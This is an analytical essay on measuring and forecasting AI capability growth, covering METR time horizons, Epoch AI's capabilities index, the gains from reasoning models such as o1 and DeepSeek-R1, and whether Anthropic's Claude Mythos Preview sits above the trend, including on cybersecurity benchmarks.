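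### Do errors become more or less likely as a task goes on?

METR's data offer some evidence on this for real software work. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a human. The 50% time horizon would then be a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and the 80% horizon would be about a third as long. But Kwa and colleagues measured a ratio closer to a fifth. Later analysts fitted curves in which the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and in 2026 Ord concluded that the rate probably does fall.

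Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve can't support that conclusion. An agent might face equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, with its chance of success halving for every extra hour of length on the hard ones and every extra 16 hours on the easy ones. Its failure rate is constant within each kind. Overall, the agent would complete 73% of one-hour tasks and 58% of two-hour tasks, so the extra hour reduces its successes by a fifth. Between eight hours and nine, its successes fall by only about 4%, because it was already failing nearly all the hard tasks. Anyone who saw only the combined curve would think the agent became more reliable as it worked.

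Real tasks do seem to be mixed in this way. If an agent's repeated attempts at a task were independent, METR's standard curve would predict that about 60% of sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but Nguyen and Fithian find that 83% are. According to Zhao, if the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with failure rates that rise, fall or stay constant within each task. A ratio of one fifth therefore leaves all three possibilities open.

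Zhao's own experiments gave results similar to those from the running sums. In four tests with two open reasoning models, he doubled the number of steps requested and compared accuracy on the steps shared by the short and long versions. Accuracy was lower in the long version every time, and longer lists of material in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. If the accuracy p is measured on short tasks, H = ln(0.5)/ln(p) is therefore likely to be too high for long ones.

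### A straight line and an exponential from the same results

The time horizon is measured in a unit everyone understands, and it is growing tenfold a year. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that we can't conclude from this that AI capability is also growing tenfold a year, because capability has no natural scale. A student who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at math than one who gets four, but nobody would say 50% better, because the test ranks the students without measuring the distance between them.

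Lewis thinks that the graphs of the ECI and the time horizon are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. The equations bear him out. The ECI's formula for a score is σ(α(C − D)), and METR's curve can be written as

P = σ(b(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

which is the same equation with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. A steady rise in C thus corresponds to exponential growth in h. By Ho and colleagues' own conversion, the rise they measured in C multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 a year and doubles it every four months.

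Nguyen and Fithian found a similar result in METR's raw data. They estimated each model's ability without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. After rescaling, their estimates almost matched the logarithms of METR's horizons. They also found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

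Lewis suggests that the exponential may have more to do with people than with AI. A person may need ten times as long to solve a problem that is slightly too hard for them. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves in even steps of difficulty will improve exponentially when measured in hours. This seems plausible, but it doesn't prove that even steps of difficulty are the true measure, because the ECI's steps depend on the assumption of a logistic curve. Epoch AI chose that curve by convention, and other S-shaped curves would fit the scores about as well but space the models differently.

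His best example compares two versions of one model. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to minutes, this gain of 426 minutes was a greater advance than everything from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was 1.3 doublings, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 (4 minutes) to Opus 4.5.

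### What stays the same on every scale

Some claims about progress don't depend on the choice of scale. Let c(t) be capability over time on one scale, and let g convert that scale to another. Any reasonable g is strictly increasing, so that a better model still gets a higher number, and continuous, so that nearly equal models get nearly equal numbers.

Suppose that c jumps on some date from c₁ to a higher value c₂. Just before that date g(c) is close to g(c₁), because g is continuous. Just afterward it is close to g(c₂), which is higher because g is strictly increasing. The jump is still there. Converting back to the original scale works in the same way, so a conversion can't create a jump where there was none. (A pass mark is not a conversion of this kind, which is why all-or-nothing scoring can create one.)

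The size of the jump, g(c₂) − g(c₁), can be any positive number, depending on how much g stretches the stretch of scale between the two values. Acceleration isn't safe either. Differentiating g(c(t)) twice gives

g″(c) · (dc/dt)² + g′(c) · d²c/dt².

If c rises in a straight line, the second term is zero, and the sign of g″ alone determines whether progress seems to speed up or slow down. An exponential conversion makes steady progress look like acceleration, and a logarithmic one makes it look like a slowdown. So "AI is accelerating" is a claim about a particular measure, even when the data are excellent.

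Developers release models one at a time, so the record moves in jumps on any scale. Calendar time is a good unit for telling an unusual jump from an ordinary release, because changing the capability scale doesn't change the date on which a model first reached a given level. AI Impacts measures a jump by the years of past progress it is worth. This measure has the same advantage, provided that forecasters convert the trend line along with the data and don't fit a new one.

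By that measure, Opus 4.6 was a modest surprise. At the seven-month doubling time, 1.3 doublings would have taken nine months, so the model was about six and a half months early. At the 3.6-month doubling time, it was about two months early. These figures are the same whether the graph shows hours or their logarithm. They are uncertain because the 12-hour estimate has a wide confidence interval, whose lower end is barely above the horizon of Opus 4.5.

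### Task length as something people pay for

The best reply to Lewis is that people care about task length for its own sake. When an aircraft maker more than doubles the range of its planes, the gain exceeds the full range of any earlier model. Nobody finds this absurd, because passengers want to travel a certain distance. Employers likewise pay for labor by the hour, so a system that can complete a 12-hour job does work that would have cost them about two and a half times as much as a 5-hour job. On this view, hours are the right measure of usefulness, whether or not they also measure intelligence. Sinha and colleagues defend continued spending on compute for this reason.

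Lewis grants part of the reply but objects that the link between horizon and economic value is loose in both directions. As horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software engineers found productivity effects ranging from a 20% loss to a gain of perhaps 20%. Coding agents then changed the way many programmers work, while the horizon simply followed its trend. He thinks money is the least bad measure of what AI is worth.

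The value of a longer time horizon also depends on whether people can divide up the work. If a 12-hour project splits into twelve one-hour pieces that someone can check, a model with a short horizon can already do most of it, and a longer horizon adds little. But if the project is hard to split, the same model may be useless until it can do the whole thing. METR deliberately chooses tasks that don't split easily, so its time horizons are a better guide to projects like this than to the many jobs that people have already learned to divide.

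Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that models' time horizons are much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's tasks with METR-style horizons that he inferred from the same models' ECI scores. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, horizons on real work would trail benchmark horizons by about 18 months at the current pace. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. If so, the exponential growth in benchmark horizons would overstate the growth in horizons on real work.

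Four months of data from one company can't establish this, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible requests. If 15% of what employees ask for is impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If 20% is impossible, the 80% horizon stays near zero however capable the model becomes.

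## Reasoning models: large gains without more pretraining

METR's time horizons began to double faster around 2024, although the best models were using little more training compute than before. In the two and a half years after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If their compute had grown fivefold a year, like that of the largest training runs, they would have used more than fifty times as much as GPT-4 by the end of that period. Some developers did train much larger models, but these were not clearly better than their rivals. Over the same period, the highest score on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) rose from 126 to 150.

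Much of this gain came after pretraining. Developers improved post-training and got better at elicitation, which means getting more out of an existing model through prompts, tools, surrounding software or more time to think.

### Measuring a technique in units of compute

Improvements that took little extra training compute were common even before reasoning models. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its initial training. Because researchers had tested these techniques on different benchmarks, the review converts each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain.

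1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute and improved by the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to score p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several tests, even though GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute. The tools therefore helped at least as much on those tests as a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The review also gives these estimates:

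| Technique | Equivalent increase in training compute | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20× on tests of facts, math and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking it to think step by step | over 9× on many benchmarks | none | 10× |
| Having a verifier choose the best of 100 answers | over 26× on a math benchmark | 0.05% | 200× |
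| Training it to follow instructions | over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many other tasks | 0.3% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and many improved it more than a 20-fold increase would. At the recent growth rate, training compute takes a year to grow fivefold and 22 months to grow 20-fold. The techniques typically had a one-time cost below 1% of the original training cost, so people other than a model's developer can often apply them. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest starting protective measures at capability levels below those that seem dangerous, as a safety buffer.

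A compute-equivalent gain can be large because the technique is good or because pretraining is a poor way to acquire the skill. The 3,900-fold gain from instruction training would correspond to five years of growth in compute, but a model that follows instructions better is not five years ahead in general. The same gain can also have very different effects on a score. In the earlier worked example, a tenfold gain could raise success from 27% to 73% on the gentle curve and from less than 1% to more than 99% on the steep one.

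Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. They also could not say how much the techniques would achieve together, or how the gains would change with model size.

### What changed with o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released early versions of o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. For years, people had been asking models to think step by step, but OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to do it well.

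OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult exam for American high school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. In simulated programming contests, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th. The gains were uneven. People who compared anonymous answers did not prefer the early version of o1 on some language tasks, and ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, found only modest scores on it.

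The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a more detailed account of its own reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to its existing model V3. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DeepSeek used simple rules to reward R1-Zero for using the required format and for giving correct answers, which a program checked by comparing them with known solutions or by running the code.

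This kind of training has a model attempt the same problem several times, then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Nobody has to write out good reasoning for the model to copy. If checking a result or abandoning a hopeless approach leads to more right answers, the model does it more often. OpenAI reports that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when one wasn't working. Such habits matter most on long tasks, where the share of errors a model repairs has a large effect on its time horizon.

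R1-Zero did well on reasoning problems, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore first trained R1 on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected answers.

Checkable problems suit this method because a program can grade a huge number of attempts quickly and consistently. But the model has to solve a problem at least occasionally, or there is no success to reinforce. If it makes 16 attempts at each problem, a success rate of 0.1% per attempt would produce at least one right answer on only 1.6% of the problems, while a rate of 5% would produce one on 56%. The gain in 2024 required little new pretraining, but it probably depended on a great deal of earlier pretraining, which may have raised success on hard problems from almost nothing to a few percent. That increase would hardly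 have shown up on a benchmark but would have made reinforcement learning far more effective.

### How much the new training was worth

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates o1's compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times as much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match it. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's earlier models to their scores. On a set of difficult science questions, the curve implied a gain of about ninefold. Estimates for other tests and models ranged from no gain to about 100-fold, with a central value of around tenfold. Training o1 probably took less than 20% more compute than training GPT-4o.

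DeepSeek's models provide a similar comparison. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the training compute of V3 at 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations and that of R1 at 4.0 × 10²⁴, an increase of 18%. Training compute normally takes about five weeks to grow that much. Yet R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI and V3 scored 133.1, a difference worth about a year of progress at the rate before o1. The comparison may even understate the gain, because DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier reasoning model. (R1's training also included ordinary fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning does not deserve all the credit.)

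Reasoning models also use more compute every time they answer. Epoch AI tried to separate the effect of this extra compute from the effect of reasoning training in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it assumed was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. About half of the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think longer. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor even with extended thinking turned off, so some of the half that Epoch credits to training probably came from longer answers. Turning extended thinking on increased the output by another factor of 10 to 20.

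### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI had historically used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model as for the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations in total, though the true figure could be higher or lower by a factor of three.

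GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier. But GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search, and scored 150.0 on the ECI, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5. At the old rate of progress, a gain of that size would have taken nearly two years. The compute comparison is uncertain here too, because Epoch AI had to infer the size of GPT-4.5's training run from evidence that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days.

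Most of that gain came before GPT-5. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reached 143 in December 2024, before GPT-4.5 was available, and o3 reached 147 in April 2025. The gain looks like a leap in August 2025 in the GPT series alone, but like several smaller steps across all of OpenAI's models.

In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining a model and $2 million on post-training it. With the new reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could produce an equally good model from $20 million of pretraining. The total cost would fall from $202 million to $22 million.

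At first, extra post-training was also much cheaper than extra pretraining. Tripling a $2 million post-training budget costs another $4 million, while tripling a $200 million pretraining budget costs another $400 million. According to Epoch AI, tripling post-training brought at least as much benefit as tripling pretraining.

The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks. The dollar figures cover only the final training run and leave out the experiments that made it possible. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and was projected to spend about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. It is also unclear what counts as part of a training run. If a large model generates training data for a smaller one, some of the large model's training compute should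 arguably count toward the smaller model's total.

OpenAI could have tried to apply the new post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the experimental compute and the training problems to do this well. OpenAI was under competitive pressure to release something soon, and Anthropic's models had been beating its models at coding. GPT-5's small training run was therefore a choice about where to use limited resources, and it doesn't show that larger pretraining runs had stopped helping.

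### Did progress speed up?

One successful technique could have kept progress on its old trend without speeding it up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses four measures to test whether the pace of progress changed: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several math benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

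The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure.

- One was a single straight line.
- One was a pair of separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others.
- One was a straight line that could bend at a point chosen by the fitting procedure.
- The other five curved upward, from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

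A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly. To guard against this, the researchers fitted each curve only to models released before a cutoff date and measured its error over the next six months. They then added one more model and repeated the process until they had used all the data.

The pair of lines predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the math index. On all three, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the upward curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the test is stronger evidence that progress sped up than evidence that it followed two straight lines. On WeirdML, the single straight line predicted best.

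Epoch AI later updated the ECI result with data up to August 2026. The record rose by about 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by about 14 among reasoning models. In September 2024 the two fitted lines were 4.7 points apart, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate and far short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for a "substantial" discontinuity. Even o1-mini, the better of the two early versions of o1, scored 136.6, which was within the range expected for a new record under the old trend.

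The change in slope had a much larger effect over time. The old trend would have brought the ECI to about 144 by June 2026. The actual record was 162.5, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, almost three years ahead of that trend. Although o1 itself was close to an ordinary release, a forecaster who treated it as one would have badly underestimated progress over the next two years.

It is less certain that reasoning models caused the change. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI placed the break in April 2024, five months before o1, with a 90% confidence interval that ended in August. That date is compatible with a change that began with o1, because the method required the old and new lines to meet and so could not represent a sudden jump. If capability jumped in September and then grew faster, lines that had to meet would do so before September. The two lines in Epoch's later analysis, extended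 backward, cross in February 2024.

Developers used more reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning and gave them more compute to answer with, all at about the same time, so the test can't separate the effects of these changes. It also doesn't show that AI began improving faster at everything, because the three measures that accelerated cover mostly math and programming, where programs can grade the answers.

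### Better models or sharper tests?

Lewis suggests that a change in the tests could explain the acceleration. Researchers released many new benchmarks from 2024 onward, mainly for math, coding and multi-step reasoning. He calculates that these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, or about twice as sharply without a statistical adjustment that shrinks the estimated slopes.

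Sharper benchmarks don't necessarily distort the ECI, because its formula estimates a separate slope, α, for each one. This works only if all the benchmarks measure the same general ability and their S-shaped curves differ only in position and steepness. If newer tests measure reasoning more than older ones did, the index gradually becomes an index of reasoning. Models that improve fastest at reasoning then seem to improve faster at everything.

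METR's time horizon may have a similar problem. Its suite combines very short tasks with longer ones, where small gains in reliability make more difference. Lewis observes that progress on the suite sped up at about the time models had mastered the short tasks and began to solve more of the long ones. If this mix of tasks caused the speedup, the time horizon and the ECI could share the same distortion, and their agreement would not independently confirm the acceleration. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a gentle slope, showed no acceleration, as expected if his explanation is right.

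But the WeirdML result fits Epoch AI's explanation equally well. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on those conditions in recent training. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

Lewis calls his case far from conclusive, since the benchmarks could have become sharper while the index corrected for the change properly. Older benchmarks may also have gentle slopes because most of the models tested on them are recent and score close to the maximum. Lewis did not recalculate the ECI with only the older or only the newer benchmarks, which would be a more direct test.

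Comparing models on the same test avoids the problem. On the same AIME, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, so new benchmarks can't explain the difference. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts across its collection of benchmarks. The reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks and gained more than five percentage points on most of the rest. The jump in 2024 was therefore real, at least on problems with definite answers.

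The faster pace since then is harder to establish this way, because models soon reach the top score on any fixed test. If the sharper benchmarks had stretched the recent part of the ECI by the full factor of 1.5, the true slope would be about 9 points a year instead of 14, still about 50% faster than the old rate. If they had stretched it by a factor of two, the slope would be 7, and most of the acceleration would disappear. The evidence for much faster progress is good in math and programming, but weaker for AI capability in general.

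### What counts as an input

A defender of smooth progress can reply that GPT-5 did not take fewer inputs than GPT-4.5, only a different mixture of them. Compute for post-training, for experiments and for answering questions costs money just as pretraining does. Let x be pretraining compute and y the compute for reasoning, both during training and while answering. Capability is then f(x, y), and its speed is

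dC/dt = (∂f/∂x)(dx/dt) + (∂f/∂y)(dy/dt).

If pretraining does not increase, the first term is zero, but capability can still rise quickly because of the second. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. OpenAI's results suggest that f is not especially steep in this direction, since o1's accuracy on the AIME rose smoothly with the logarithms of training compute and thinking time. On this account, premise 3 holds, but premise 1 failed because one of the inputs suddenly began to grow much faster.

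This is a good explanation of what happened, but it would have been little help in predicting it. In the summer of 2024, someone with perfect figures for OpenAI's total spending on research compute would have seen steady growth. To forecast the acceleration, they would have needed to know that a small budget item was about to become one of the most productive, which they could not have learned from the budget alone.

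New algorithms are even harder to treat as an input. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress by how much it reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but some forecasters multiply training compute by software efficiency to get "effective compute." If a model suddenly improves with the same training compute, its effective compute also rises suddenly, by definition. A tenfold compute-equivalent gain from o1 then counts as a tenfold increase in inputs, and no result could contradict the claim that capability follows inputs smoothly.

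Estimates of software progress vary so much that in practice they barely constrain the claim. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three that range from about threefold to fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of capability and estimates about 60-fold. Combined with fivefold growth in training compute, these figures imply that effective compute grows 15-fold to 300-fold a year.

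The claim can be tested if forecasters choose the inputs in advance, measure them independently of the results (in operations, dollars or tokens per answer), and specify how capability depends on them. By this standard, the argument did moderately badly in 2024. Forecasters could not have used pretraining compute and total spending to predict a jump worth about nine months of progress or the faster trend that followed. But once developers had the new method, its returns were smooth enough to extrapolate.

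A similar surprise could be larger if it came later. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* distinguishes algorithms that help models of any size from those that depend on a lot of compute. Reasoning training seems to belong to the second group, since a weak model rarely solves hard problems and so has few successes to learn from. If researchers had discovered it after several more years of pretraining, they might have gained much more from it at once. Ngo feared this could happen with overlooked ideas in general.

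### How long the faster growth can last

Post-training compute could grow quickly because it started from a small base. If pretraining uses 100 units of compute, and post-training starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold every four months, post-training would match pretraining after eight months.

| Month | Post-training | Total | Growth in total since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | – |
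| 4 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 8 | 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 12 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5-fold |

The first tenfold increase in post-training compute adds almost nothing to total training compute. The third requires the total to grow more than fivefold in four months, while the long-run trend is an increase of only about 70% over the same period. In September 2025, Epoch AI concluded that post-training could not keep growing at its recent rate for much more than a year. It expected developers to return to larger training runs overall, and GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

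The ECI had not clearly slowed a year later. The best score in mid-August 2026 was about two points below the trend, or seven weeks behind, which is well within normal variation. In November, Epoch AI still put the pace at 14 points a year. Developers may have been able to enlarge both pretraining and post-training without waiting for new construction, because they had kept building data centers while their training runs grew slowly.

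Cost limits how far longer thinking can raise accuracy. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of thinking time, each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the cost of an answer by the same factor. At the recent rate of improvement in chip performance per dollar, better chips alone would take almost six years to offset a tenfold increase in that cost. A company might pay that much more to prove a theorem or find a security flaw, but not to answer every customer's question.

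Reinforcement learning also needs suitable problems, many of which developers have to build by hand. Math and programming offer plenty of tasks that a program can grade, but creative writing offers few, and reasoning models barely improved on a creative writing benchmark in Epoch AI's comparison. Developers are trying to widen the range of tasks they can train on. In 2025, OpenAI worked on more general techniques for hard-to-verify tasks as part of its entry for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

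## Claude Mythos Preview: a model ahead of the trend

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them without human help. Anthropic offered it only to organizations that maintain important software, for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports "a striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, which the company had released two months earlier. Mythos Preview seemed to be well above the trend when it appeared, whereas o1, the first reasoning model, had started a faster trend but was itself close to an ordinary release.

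### Anthropic's slope-ratio test

Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). The AECI uses Epoch AI's method but adds many internal benchmarks, so its scores don't match Epoch's. To look for a change of pace, Anthropic took the models that had set a new company record, plotted their scores over time, and picked one model as a breakpoint. It fitted one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 1 would mean no change.

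Anthropic ran the test with each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. The estimated rate of progress after the break ranged from 1.86 times the earlier rate, with the break at Opus 4.5, to 4.3 times, with the break at Opus 4.6.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, nine days after Mythos Preview, it fitted a line to the scores of its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend (5.8/13.6 = 0.43 years).

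A single early model is enough to produce the whole range of ratios. Let m be the old slope in points per month, d the number of months by which the new model is ahead, and τ the number of months since the breakpoint. If the breakpoint lies on the old line, the second line has to rise by mτ to keep up with the trend and by another md to reach the new model. Therefore

slope ratio = (mτ + md)/(mτ) = 1 + d/τ.

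With d = 5.1, a breakpoint two months earlier gives a ratio of 3.6 and one four and a half months earlier gives 2.1, close to Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. If Anthropic had released an ordinary model a week before Mythos Preview and used it as the breakpoint, the ratio would have been about 23. Because the ratio mostly reflects how recently the previous model came out, the five-month gap is a better measure of how surprising Mythos Preview was.

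Even that figure is rough. A later calculation gave Mythos Preview's score a 95% confidence interval of 156.2 to 162.8, which is wider than the gap. With that margin, the model is between three and nine months ahead, before allowing for any error in the trend line. The interval is wide because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy to show how good the model was.

The slope ratio stayed fairly stable when Anthropic left out groups of benchmarks. Anthropic also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each past release, because the newest model on a chart can look exceptional until the next one arrives. But it says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

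### Where later models landed

With only one model above the trend line, nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or jumped once. Later models could settle this, because they would rise further and further above the old line if progress had sped up, but stay about as far above it as Mythos Preview if it had jumped once.

Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 points above the old line, or less than a month ahead. The table gives the scores Anthropic published with its later releases. Anthropic recalculates every score each time, so scores are comparable only within a row.

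| Published with | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 154.1 | 155.5 | 158.3 | – | – | – |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | – | – | 158.9 | 161.3 | – | – |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | – | – | – | 159.5 | 160.7 | 162.0 |

Mythos 5 came out nine weeks after Mythos Preview and scored 2.4 points higher. At the old slope, the gain over that time would have been 2.3 points, and at the steepest slope in Anthropic's test it would have been about 10. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was on a trend line with the old slope, shifted upward by the jump. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and also found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, although METR had too few hard tasks to find the model's limits.

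Mythos 5.1 added another 2.5 points in about three months, slightly less than the old slope predicts. Anthropic now describes Mythos Preview as a one-time event that raised the whole trend line without making later progress faster. The scores support this only loosely. Between June and September, Anthropic recalculated Mythos 5's score and lowered it by 1.8 points, nearly a third of the size of the jump. Anthropic also based its score for Opus 4.8 on only 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for previous launches.

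The latest model, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. METR (2026) judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this mainly on the model's strong performance at speeding up the training of a small language model on a limited budget, and on information from Anthropic. The improvement need not be another departure from the trend, which is steep enough that a model can fit it and still be clearly better than one from two months before.

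The reason the line moved is less clear. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. Alternatively, Mythos Preview may have been a larger kind of model than the Opus series, which would explain why Opus 4.7 and 4.8 stayed near the old line and why Mythos Preview cost several times as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If so, part of the jump in capability came from a jump in inputs, and premise 1 failed instead of premise 3. Without a reliable figure for the model's training compute, outsiders can't separate the two explanations. Any advantage the Mythos series had was short-lived, since by September Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5.

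### Ahead of Anthropic, or ahead of everyone?

The five-month figure compares Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's earlier models. *How good is Mythos?*, a skeptical analysis from May 2026, compares Mythos Preview with models from all developers. Using public benchmark scores and Epoch AI's code, it estimates an ECI of about 160.4, one month ahead of the industry's trend. Replacing one benchmark and adding a few others raises the estimate to 161.5, or two months ahead. The uncertainty ranges for these leads run from one month behind to four and a half months ahead.

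The two results are compatible because Anthropic had been slightly behind the industry trend. Converting Mythos Preview's AECI score directly to Epoch AI's scale gives 161, which is 1.6 months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.6 scored 155.2 on the same scale, which is nearly 1.5 months behind if the trend rises by about 14 points a year, as Epoch AI estimates. Anthropic therefore gained about three months on the industry, and almost half of that was catching up.

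*How good is Mythos?* also shows how much Mythos Preview's lead over the trend varies between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, the model was ten months ahead. On the newer SWE-bench Pro, it was about three months ahead, and on OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, it was on trend. The model would therefore look further ahead on a collection of benchmarks with many programming tests than on a collection with few.

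The ten-month figure is also suspect. OpenAI had checked 138 of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and found 59.4% of them faulty. These faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole test. Many had automatic checks that rejected correct solutions or required features the problem never mentioned. A model should therefore score at most about 84% without luck, cheating or memorized answers, yet Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Anthropic examined memorization and does not consider it the main reason for the model's improvement. But the model must have passed more than half of the faulty problems to get that score, which is still hard to explain without memorization.

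The size of Mythos Preview's lead also depends on how it is dated, and several dates are reasonable. The comparison dates other models from their public release, but Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic published its results. Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, on June 9. If Mythos Preview had reached the public only then, it would have been three months ahead of Anthropic's old trend line instead of five, and perhaps not ahead of the industry at all. But Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24.

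### A clearer jump in exploiting flaws

Mythos Preview's lead was larger in cybersecurity, the reason for its restricted release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into an index, using a modified version of the ECI method. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

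A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had pooled the available security results and put Mythos Preview less than one month ahead of the trend, slightly behind GPT-5.5. There are good reasons to prefer Epoch's estimate. Some of the earlier results came from an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, and the version Anthropic's partners received was much stronger. Several of the tests had also become too easy to separate the two models. On CyberGym, which the skeptical analysis treats as its best evidence, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI suspects that faults in the test leave little room for higher scores. The gap between the models was large on harder tests that came out later.

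The UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks on computer networks show how scoring affects the size of a jump. In one simulation, Opus 4.6 completed 28 of the 32 steps in the best of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in three of its ten attempts. The success rate for the whole attack rose from 0% to 30%, but anyone tracking the number of steps completed would have expected it. The finished version of Mythos Preview also completed the institute's harder simulation in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

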